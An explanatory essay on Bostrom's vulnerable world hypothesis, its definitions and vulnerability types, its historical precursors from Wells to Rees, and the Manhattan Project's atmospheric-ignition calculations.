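# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the Types of Civilizational Vulnerability

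## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if people keep inventing things, they will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world order changes in certain ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard definition in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated as a working paper in 2018 and published in *Global Policy* in 2019. Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe retold the argument for general readers in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021).

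The hypothesis is about technology in general. Many of the illustrations involve nuclear weapons and much of the practical advice concerns biotechnology, but whether the hypothesis is true depends mostly on inventions that nobody has made yet.

### The urn of invention

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial. Gray balls, among which he includes nuclear weapons, are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it.

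Most of the balls drawn so far have been white. The human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and income, living standards and life expectancy have all risen over the last two centuries. The effect on other animals is harder to judge, given factory farming. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because he doesn't think past technology policy was particularly careful or wise.

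Bostrom finds no human civilization that was destroyed, as opposed to transformed, by its own inventions, though some were destroyed by inventions made elsewhere. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to finish off the Neanderthals. He allows that a few local populations may have ruined themselves, such as the Easter Islanders, who on one well-known account cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse.

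People can draw balls from the urn but cannot put them back. A published discovery stays known, and even if everyone forgot it, later researchers could find it again. Bostrom therefore concludes that if the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, someone will eventually pull it out.

Even if the urn contains a black ball, people may never draw it, because the stock of possible technologies, unlike the balls in an ordinary urn, may never run out. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) remarks in a footnote to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that people will probably never find most of the technologies that nature allows, because the number of possible designs is exponentially large. The formal version of the hypothesis avoids this problem because it is about capabilities that people will in fact reach.

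### The definition, clause by clause

Bostrom's formal version of the hypothesis states that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it sufficiently exits the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, with its limited policing and limited global governance.

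The hypothesis applies only if technological development continues. A world that stopped inventing might never draw a black ball, however many its urn held. Bostrom does not regard stopping as a serious option, because it would require people everywhere to give up nearly all inventive activity, and he rates the permanent stagnation that would follow as an existential catastrophe in itself. The hypothesis also sets no date, so "at some point" could mean next year or the year 5000.

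The phrase "a set of capabilities" covers more than the image of a single ball suggests, because danger may come from several technologies together, or from one technology in the absence of another. Nielsen's example is fire, which is much easier to live with in a society that has fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and fire laws. He takes the hypothesis to be about whether humanity is likely to pass through a collection of technologies in which catastrophe is almost inevitable.

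"Extremely likely" is not defined numerically. It describes the chance of devastation once people have the dangerous capabilities and the world order has stayed as it is, which is separate from the chance that the hypothesis is true. Someone might think there is only a 10 per cent chance that people will ever reach such capabilities, and still agree that devastation would almost surely follow if they did.

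The lack of a time limit causes more trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that today's nuclear arsenals carried a 1 per cent chance of a devastating war each year. The chance of at least one such war would be about 10 per cent over ten years and about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) over three hundred. Over a long enough period, nuclear weapons might therefore already meet the definition, although Bostrom classes them as a gray ball. He seems to have shorter periods in mind, though the formal definition does not specify them. In one of his scenarios, where a small team could make a pathogen that kills billions, he expects destruction within a few years.

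How far the world order would have to change depends on the particular danger, so no fixed amount of policing or governance counts as "sufficiently" exiting. Read strictly, this makes the exception true by definition, since an exit that failed to prevent devastation would not have been sufficient. Bostrom's informal gloss gives the exception content by describing the necessary measures as "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented". Someone who thinks that ordinary regulation, of the sort that states already apply to explosives or poisons, could cope with every future invention is therefore rejecting the hypothesis, not just proposing an easy way to avoid the danger.

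### The semi-anarchic default condition

The default condition is a world order with three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the means of surveillance and interception that would make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. States have no dependable way of solving coordination problems or protecting what they hold in common, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
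- Diverse motivations. A large population of actors, both people and states, has a wide and recognizably human spread of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, for money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

In international relations, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. Bostrom's term covers this anarchy "at the top" and also anarchy "at the bottom", among individuals and other small actors. Even a well-run state cannot perfectly control the people inside it. Murder and rape, for example, still happen although governments forbid them and work hard to prevent them. Bostrom treats anarchy at either level as a matter of degree.

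A state's inability to stop every crime is tolerable as long as one person can do only limited damage. A police force that stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempted murders would be remarkably effective. But if it stopped 999 of 1,000 attempts to destroy a city, one city would still be destroyed. This could happen even if every government cooperated with every other.

Bostrom lists four responses to a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. Restricting development would make the opening condition of the hypothesis false, and each of the other three would remove one feature of the default condition. He sees only limited promise in restriction and in changed motives, so he devotes much of his article to policing and governance. He also allows for a partial exit. For example,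 he counts a world that had built very strong policing capacity, but kept most of it in reserve, as having left the default condition in one respect.

Nielsen finds the definition interesting but "somewhat problematic". Its policing and governance clauses describe a civilization mostly by what it lacks, and words such as "governance" may have no clear meaning for beings very unlike humans. This matters because he wants to apply the hypothesis to intelligent species in general. The three features are clear enough to use for human societies.

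### How bad devastation has to be

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. In a population of about eight billion, 15 per cent is some 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of world population, Bostrom notes, this is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression, by comparison, probably cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, and the world economy made up most of that loss in a few years.

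Meeting either test is enough. An event that halved the world's output for twelve years would count even if it killed hardly anyone, and so would a pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity, even if the survivors recovered quickly.

Bostrom sets the threshold for civilizational devastation below extinction because he wants to know whether the results of staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and he thinks people would accept drastic measures to avoid much less than extinction. Someone highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably still want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Someone attached to national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. Both judgements assume that the measure is necessary and would work.

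Bostrom also names a stronger version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), which claims that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe occurs by default. Such a catastrophe would either drive intelligent life that began on Earth to extinction or permanently blight its future. x-VWH implies the ordinary hypothesis, but the ordinary hypothesis does not imply x-VWH. For example, an argument that some future weapon would almost certainly kill two billion people supports the ordinary hypothesis but leaves x-VWH open, because the other six billion might rebuild. The urn metaphor obscures this difference because a black ball destroys the civilization that invents it, while the formal definition of the ordinary hypothesis includes disasters that most people would survive.

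### How vulnerabilities open and close

A vulnerability begins when a dangerous capability becomes available. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and the vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the method. It ends when protective technology makes it reasonably practical to keep the damage within acceptable limits, or when technological regress puts the capability out of reach again. Regress alone may not be enough, because existing weapons could outlast the ability to build new ones. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable.

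Unlike closing a vulnerability, stabilizing the world against it leaves the dangerous capability in place but changes the world order enough to keep that capability from leading to catastrophe. For example, a cheap vaccine that made an engineered pathogen harmless would close a vulnerability, while a police system that reliably caught everyone who tried to release the pathogen would stabilize the world against it for as long as the system lasted.

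Bostrom uses "technology" to mean more than machines. The term includes scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies, concepts and memes, so a black ball could in principle be a doctrine or a way of organizing people. He suggests, for instance, that a new system of financial incentives built on cryptography might let criminal enterprises grow far larger or do far more harm than they can now. Remedies such as a surveillance system or a world government are also technologies in this sense, and so come from the same urn. He concedes in a note that either one could in theory raise civilization's total vulnerability.

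The hypothesis does not cover dangers that human progress does not cause, such as a barrage of meteors. Bostrom thinks technology is plausibly the greater risk, though he finds this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe. He adds that the comparison may change for someone who gives great weight to losses already under way, such as deaths from ageing, which further progress might prevent.

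### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by the way in which devastation comes about, and gives each type a scenario.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set off a disaster by bad luck | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter, and with it the Earth, into strange matter |
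| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | "Easy nukes": individuals can make nuclear bombs from common materials |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power can destroy its rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate |
| Type-2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming": the climate heats up several times as much as it really does for the same emissions |

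All four scenarios are imaginary examples of what a black ball might look like, so they are not evidence that the urn contains one. Bostrom and van der Merwe leave Type-0 out of their essay.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, and adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident that VWH is false". Bostrom and van der Merwe repeat both claims. They are consistent, since a person can doubt the hypothesis and still think it too early to dismiss.

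Nielsen approves because a question can be valuable before anyone has the answer, and then asks what kind of statement the hypothesis is. Nobody can test it in the usual way. The closest thing to a test would be someone inventing a cheap technology that wiped out humanity, and even that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also covers all possible future technologies, which are too many to examine. He thinks people can still judge how plausible it is from what they already know. Humans probably did not suspect fire, nuclear weapons or pandemics in advance, and he takes this as a reason for caution.

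He proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough opposite of Bostrom's claim, though not its exact negation. It holds that even in the semi-anarchic default condition, people are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. Both could be true of the same world. For example, some future technology might almost guarantee the death of a fifth of humanity, which meets the 15 per cent threshold, while no technology ever threatens to kill the rest. The Friendly World Hypothesis is therefore a closer rival to x-VWH than to VWH.

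The hypothesis could be true without civilization being doomed. Bostrom says this would be "bad news", but the hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the default condition persists, and he thinks several responses could in principle stabilize the world.

Bostrom's position on surveillance and world government is easier to misread, and several headlines in 2019 presented him as recommending mass surveillance as the way to save humanity. He does argue that a *general* ability to stabilize the world, whatever technologies are invented, would require greatly amplified preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a monitoring device. He says this need gives us a pro tanto reason for such measures, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and that its strength is roughly proportional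 to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also names dangers, including despots whom nobody can overthrow and a world government that fails everywhere at once, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

Bostrom is partly responsible for the misreading. He argues for these powers at length but deliberately says little about their drawbacks, because he considers them well known. The policy summary at the head of the article also states, with little hedging, that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill on a huge scale would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Strictly, this is a claim about what complete protection would require, and someone could accept it and still think complete protection is not worth the drawbacks.

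The reason also supports only some kinds of power. It supports the ability to police acts that almost everyone condemns, and the ability to resolve the few global conflicts and coordination failures that could devastate civilization. It has no bearing on whether states should cooperate about anything else, and it doesn't require the power to be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose the necessary measures on everyone else in an emergency would theoretically be satisfactory.

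## Who warned of this before Bostrom?

For about a century before Bostrom, writers had feared that technology would outgrow the world's political order. The early ones worried mainly about atomic bombs and concluded that states would have to give up war or even their independence. By 2000, writers had turned to technologies that a few private individuals might use to kill on the same scale.

### Wells's atomic war

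In *The World Set Free* (1914), the English novelist H. G. Wells described a war fought with atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. He took much of the science from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. The bombs contain a fictional element, Carolinum, which nobody can stop once it starts to react. It gives out half of its remaining energy every seventeen days, so a large bomb goes on erupting for years. In the war, which Wells set in 1956, airmen bomb Berlin and break the sea walls of Holland, and the disaster frightens the world's rulers into forming a single government.

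Wells gave two reasons why the old order could not last. The power to destroy kept growing, while the ability to escape did not. Destruction had also become so easy that "any little body of malcontents" could cause it, which changed the work of the police as well as armies. In his imagined 1950s, even children know that a man can carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. Wells thus describes both of Bostrom's kinds of anarchy, among states and among individuals, although states do the damage in the war itself.

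Wells put his thesis more directly in a 1921 preface, arguing that scientific knowledge had made separate sovereign states impossible and that trying to keep them would bring one disaster after another and might destroy humanity. Like Bostrom, he argued that continued scientific progress leads to devastation unless the political order changes. But he treated disaster as practically certain, did not say how bad it had to be, and always meant the end of national sovereignty when he called for political change.

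By then Wells also doubted that the change would come. In the novel, a catastrophe sets off what he called an "epidemic of sanity" among rulers. The real war of 1914–18 had produced only a weak League of Nations without the United States or Russia, and he wondered whether the disaster had been too small or too slow to shock anyone. This gives some reason to question whether a first, limited catastrophe would scare states into cooperating before a worse one arrived.

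### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had read Wells's novel before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when he was living in London after fleeing Germany. As Bostrom retells the story, Szilard read in a newspaper on 12 September that the physicist Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed him so much that he went for a walk, during which he saw how it might be done. If a neutron struck a nucleus and released two neutrons, those could strike two more nuclei, and the number of reactions would double at each step.

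Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, because nobody discovered uranium fission until the end of 1938. He patented the idea in 1934 anyway, and the Nuclear Museum notes that parts of the patent were wrong. Patents normally make inventions public, and Katja Grace asked Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about this puzzle in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilard avoided publication by assigning the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret.

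News of fission reached the United States in January 1939. Szilard suspected that a splitting uranium nucleus released extra neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Enrico Fermi, working on the same problem at Columbia University, wanted to play the possibility down. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean assuming that the chain reaction would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would and taking every precaution.

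Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear physicist, proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to release neutrons. He already had a hint of what Joliot was doing. According to a history in Physics Today, a secretary at Columbia had mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris that read "Joliot's experiments secret".

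Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, records that in the spring of 1939 Szilard, Fermi, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in an effort to stop the publication of fission research. Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had published one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication then went on freely for about another year, although a few authors held papers back. Szilard's own letter with Walter Zinn on fast neutrons from uranium, due on 1 April 1939, came out two weeks later.

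In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to censor publication. According to *Scientists with a secret* in Physics Today, the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt. It kept two papers on a new element, later named plutonium, out of print until after the war. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had sent them to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941 (APS News, 2024). The physicist Edward Condon agreed with the journal's editor, John Tate, that further delay would harm research.

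Secrecy may also have misled Germany. The Columbia group withheld its measurement showing that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to serve as a cheap material for slowing them in a reactor. German physicists relied on their own mistaken measurement and gave up on graphite. How much this delayed them is uncertain, because nobody knows what they would have done with the American figure.

Some people say Szilard foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. *New report* (2015), from the California research institute MIRI, introduced a study by Grace of whether that is true. His foresight is hard to dispute, but his success is more doubtful, since secrecy kept results out of print but did not prevent the bomb from being built. Szilard also helped to start the American project by persuading Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in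 1949 with the help of spies and, on Bostrom's account, would have done so within another year or two without them.

Szilard's concern was close to the idea of a black ball, but he was thinking of one weapon and one enemy and made no general claim about technology. His campaign also had advantages that similar efforts would often lack. Few people could do the work, most of them knew one another, and a bomb needed industrial plants that only a government could build. Bostrom uses Szilard in a thought experiment about easily made nuclear bombs, which would not need such plants.

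### The abolition of war

On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that secrecy could offer only a short lead once the United States had used the bomb. He spoke there only six times in almost forty years as a peer, according to *Russell in the Lords*.

In his speech to Parliament, Russell predicted that atomic bombs would soon become much more destructive and much cheaper (Hansard, 1945). He added that because an atomic bomb reaches temperatures like those inside the sun, it might set off a far larger explosion by fusing hydrogen into heavier elements. The United States tested such a device seven years later. Russell thought all this was bound to happen if scientific civilization continued, and he asked whether a scientific society could survive or must destroy itself.

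He answered that it could survive only if people abolished great wars, not just made them rare. He had no faith in treaties banning the bomb, because nobody could enforce them and a state seriously considering war would lose more by obeying than by cheating. He wanted an international body with sole control of atomic weapons and enough strength to fight a great power, and he expected such a system to sustain itself once it existed. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the United Nations never adopted it.

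Russell came close to the vulnerable world hypothesis. He assumed that technology would continue to progress and asked what political order would let civilization survive it. But he considered only war between states, and only one family of weapons. Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, thought that limit was unavoidable because it was impossible to protect people from "all possible scientific inventions in the future". He said that governments could deal only with the secrets they knew about. Bostrom is interested in a *general* ability to stabilize the world, which is what Maugham thought impossible.

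So far no one has had to make Russell's choice between ending war and ending civilization. States still fight wars, but no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties and other efforts against proliferation, which suggests that Russell was too dismissive of paper agreements. Russell would probably have answered that the treaties have not yet had to survive a war between great powers. Bostrom's own explanation relies heavily on luck, and eighty years without a nuclear war can't settle whether he or Russell is right.

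In 1955, with hydrogen bombs in American and Soviet hands, Russell published the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Einstein had signed it days before he died. Nine other scientists also signed, including Joliot, who had refused Szilard's request in 1939. Russell reused lines from his writing of the 1940s, as the editors' notes in *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47* show. The signatories asked whether people would put an end to the human race or renounce war. They thought an agreement to ban hydrogen bombs would help reduce tension, but warned that it would collapse once war broke out because each side would build them for fear that the other would. Their worry was extinction, so their warning is closer to Bostrom's existential-risk version of the hypothesis than to the ordinary one. But they said only that a war with hydrogen bombs might end humanity, a much weaker claim than Bostrom's "extremely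 likely".

### A world too small for its technology

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) gave a more general argument. He had helped build the hydrogen bomb and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He thought the world faced a crisis because the environment in which technology had to develop was "both undersized and underorganized".

Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution gave people more energy, better means of control and faster communications, which let them carry out large operations more quickly. Because human reaction times and habits stayed much the same, people used the extra speed mostly to work over larger areas in the same time, and states and economies grew to match. For about a century and a half this growth also relieved political tensions, because there was somewhere to expand. The size of the Earth limits such growth,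 and von Neumann believed that the world had nearly reached that limit.

John von Neumann saw the first signs of danger in war. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a serious defeat, and only Russia could absorb one without collapsing. Better aircraft and communications alone might have made Russia too small as well, so nuclear weapons only completed a process already under way. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. A minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

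Of the earlier writers, von Neumann is the closest to Bostrom on the role of technology in general. He thought that technologies were always useful, directly or indirectly, but that their combined effect, rather than accidents or human error, made the world less stable. His "underorganized" world corresponds to Bostrom's limited global governance, but he does not discuss small groups or individuals in his argument. He also tied the crisis to the years up to 1980. Because he declined to predict a war, the peaceful end of that period doesn't refute him, but it does show how hard it is to tell when such an argument has failed.

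Von Neumann and Bostrom differ most about the remedy. Von Neumann recommended only "small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. He thought bans on dangerous technology were hopeless because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. His advice is reasonable as long as people can notice a mistake and recover from it. It works much less well against the inventions that trouble Bostrom most, because in some of his scenarios the protective system must be in place before anyone invents the technology. Someone who thinks dangers usually arrive gradually, with time to respond, has good reason to prefer von Neumann's approach.

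### When knowledge is enough

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, moved the argument from states to individuals in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote the essay for *Wired* after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about the future of intelligent machines.

Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. To make a nuclear weapon, a state needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually needed large-scale programmes. The newer technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause accidents or misuse them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Engineered organisms and tiny robots might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Companies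 were developing these technologies for profit, so governments could not keep the work inside a few national laboratories.

Joy's warning very nearly describes Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, and what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, Joy called "extreme individuals". Joy also said that ideas cannot be put back in a box, much as Bostrom says that balls cannot be put back in his urn. But Joy's case depended on forecasts about particular technologies. He thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", nanoscale machines that could build almost anything, was quite likely within twenty years, and that has not happened. The vulnerable world hypothesis does not depend on any one invention, so a failed forecast does little to weaken it.

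Joy rejected the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of artificial immune system to protect living things from dangerous replicating machines. He objected that it might malfunction and attack the living things instead, and he thought any shield would arrive too late. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the unconditional American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons.

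The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. Joy accepted that inspection would be hard, because inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories, on an unprecedented scale, in industries whose military and civilian uses overlap. He expected strong resistance from companies protecting their secrets and people protecting their privacy. He therefore faced a smaller version of Bostrom's surveillance problem, although he hoped that ethical codes and whistleblowers would help solve it.

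Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies would inevitably be developed, and he recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of giving up whole fields. He argued that giving them up would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise. He took some comfort from the fact that defenders had so far contained computer viruses, which also copy themselves. Still, Joy quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance" of getting through.

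Bostrom's position takes something from each of them. Like Kurzweil, he doubts that humanity will stop inventing. But guidelines influence only people who are willing to follow them, so they do little to stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses is also weak, because most viruses do limited damage and users can repair their machines afterwards.

### Rees on error and terror

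The best-known estimate comes from the British astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that our present civilization had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the twenty-first century. He was confident enough about the biological danger to make a public bet on it, which the psychologist Steven Pinker later accepted.

Rees distinguished error from terror. Errors are disasters nobody intends, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, and terror is deliberate destruction by a small group or a single person. This distinction resembles the one between Bostrom's Type-0 and Type-1 vulnerabilities, but doesn't match it exactly. A careless technician who releases a virus that most laboratories handle safely has made an error in Rees's sense, but has not revealed the kind of hidden risk that Type-0 requires.

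Rees's figure is a personal judgement about how one century will end. It combines the chances that someone invents a dangerous technology, that someone misuses it, and that governments respond in time. Joy quotes a similar figure from the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Readers can tell from such estimates how worried Rees and Leslie were, but not which part of the problem worried them.

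### What Bostrom added

Most of the ideas behind the hypothesis were therefore available by 2003. Bostrom's main contribution was to state the danger as a conditional claim about what happens if technology keeps advancing and the semi-anarchic default condition remains. An optimist who expects states to reform in time can accept that claim while rejecting Rees's odds. Wells and Russell also thought survival depended on political change, but they had already decided which change was needed, whereas Bostrom thinks that depends on the technology.

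Bostrom also set a numerical threshold for devastation, which can be used to judge whether a particular danger qualifies. Russell spoke of the end of civilized mankind and Joy of extinction, while Rees's "present civilization" could fall in many ways.

Separating the types shows why the earlier remedies were incomplete. Abolishing war would not stop one of Joy's extreme individuals from releasing a pathogen, and giving up three fields of research would not make two nuclear powers trust each other. Bostrom proposes surveillance and policing for inventions that let individuals kill on a mass scale, and stronger ways of settling disputes between states for weapons that reward whoever strikes first. Small harms that add up require some way to make very many actors restrain themselves, through policing or governance depending on who the actors are. These remedies fit Type-0 least well, because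 a hidden risk can cause disaster even when everyone involved is cooperating.

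## Could an invention destroy civilization by accident?

In 1942, while physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, were discussing how an atomic bomb might work, Edward Teller raised the concern that it could ignite the air. The explosion would create temperatures like those at the centre of the sun, at which nitrogen nuclei might fuse. The energy released might heat the neighbouring air and fuse more nitrogen, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

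Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Chicago to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool. Compton later recalled that they had agreed on the need for more experiments. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute", having found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists were relying on theory when they exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, which did not ignite the atmosphere.

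### What the Los Alamos report calculated

A year after Trinity, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. The region gains energy from fusing nitrogen and loses it through X-rays, which the electrons in the hot gas give off and which escape because the surrounding air is transparent enough. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and the reaction dies out as long as this ratio stays above 1.

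Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous one. For example, one version of the calculation ignored the electrical repulsion that normally keeps slow nuclei apart. Even so, the energy loss exceeded the energy gain at every temperature. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but they thought only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach those temperatures. They also found that a hot region big enough to keep the reaction going would lose additional energy because its light would carry off energy from the fast-moving electrons.

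The three physicists were less confident in their conclusion than at the start of their report. They thought it "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but allowed a remote chance that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called for further work. Popular accounts often say the scientists put the odds of disaster at around three in a million, though the figure varies. LA-602 gives only a safety margin and no probability.

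Later research filled most of the gaps. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, and found that the nitrogen rate was lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1975, after an article had revived the old fear, the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation on modern computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the largest bomb anyone has tested, with fusion rates set far above the measured ones. The reactions stopped within a fraction of a second, after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. Batzel, the laboratory's director, called a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea "completely impossible".

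Bethe made a different kind of argument in a 1946 article, since reissued by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe (2020) pointed out that the material around an atomic bomb stays much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be rarer there. This comparison is valuable because it does not require a complete list of possible reactions, and such lists can have gaps. LA-602 left out a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The reaction did not ignite anything, but Wiescher and Langanke note that by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

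### Castle Bravo and "Castle Bravissimo"

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It released 15, equal to about a thousand Hiroshima bombs. The designers had assumed that only the lithium-6 in the fuel would contribute energy, but the lithium-7 contributed more. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

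The designers understood the relevant physics but had described the explosion too narrowly, so Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, class the mistake as a failure of the model, not of the theory. The example is disturbing because the designers were leading experts working on something they knew to be dangerous. The ignition calculation was less fragile, because Teller and his colleagues had deliberately overestimated the danger, while the Bravo team was trying to predict the actual yield. An error of the same proportion in the ignition calculation would probably not have mattered, but Bravo makes it easier to believe that Teller's team could have omitted a reaction powerful enough to overwhelm the margin.

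Bostrom calls it lucky that the scientists got the Castle Bravo calculation wrong and not the Trinity one. He imagines a scenario, which he names "Castle Bravissimo", in which human history ends in 1945 because a nuclear explosion does ignite the atmosphere. Physicists in that world could miss the danger as easily as ours missed the contribution of lithium-7 to Castle Bravo.

Bostrom suggests that the first atomic test, which looks like a perfect case of potential destruction by accident, might have gone ahead even if its planners had known of the danger. Suppose careful work had shown a 1 per cent chance that the test would destroy all life, and that another ten years of study would have settled the question. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to an expected loss of 23 million lives, not counting future generations. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably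 have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not wait, and they might have gone ahead to keep Germany from being the only country with the bomb.

In that version nobody wants the disaster, but it happens because rivals cannot trust each other to hold back. Bostrom classes it as a Type-2a vulnerability because powerful actors had an incentive to go ahead. The harm is probabilistic and takes the form of a risk externality, since the people taking the risk impose it on everyone else. In the real history, the German armaments minister Albert Speer later suggested that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that this may have cooled Hitler's interest in a bomb. If so, the fear that Germany would ignore such a risk might have been mistaken, and each side might have taken a gamble that neither wanted.

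### The test for a Type-0 case

Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as a technology with a hidden risk, such that the default outcome of discovering it is "inadvertent civilizational devastation". He uses "inadvertent" strictly, to exclude cases like the race with Germany. The disaster must come from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. In a Type-0 case, the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate properly, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. An AI system that everyone concerned had wrongly judged safe would also fit this description.

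The "bad luck" in a Type-0 vulnerability is finding a technology that has a high chance of causing disaster, but whose danger the usual checks do not reveal. Suppose instead that scientists correctly estimate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, the whole world agrees to accept the risk, and the Earth is then destroyed. They would have been extremely unlucky, but this would not be a Type-0 vulnerability, because devastation was not the default outcome.

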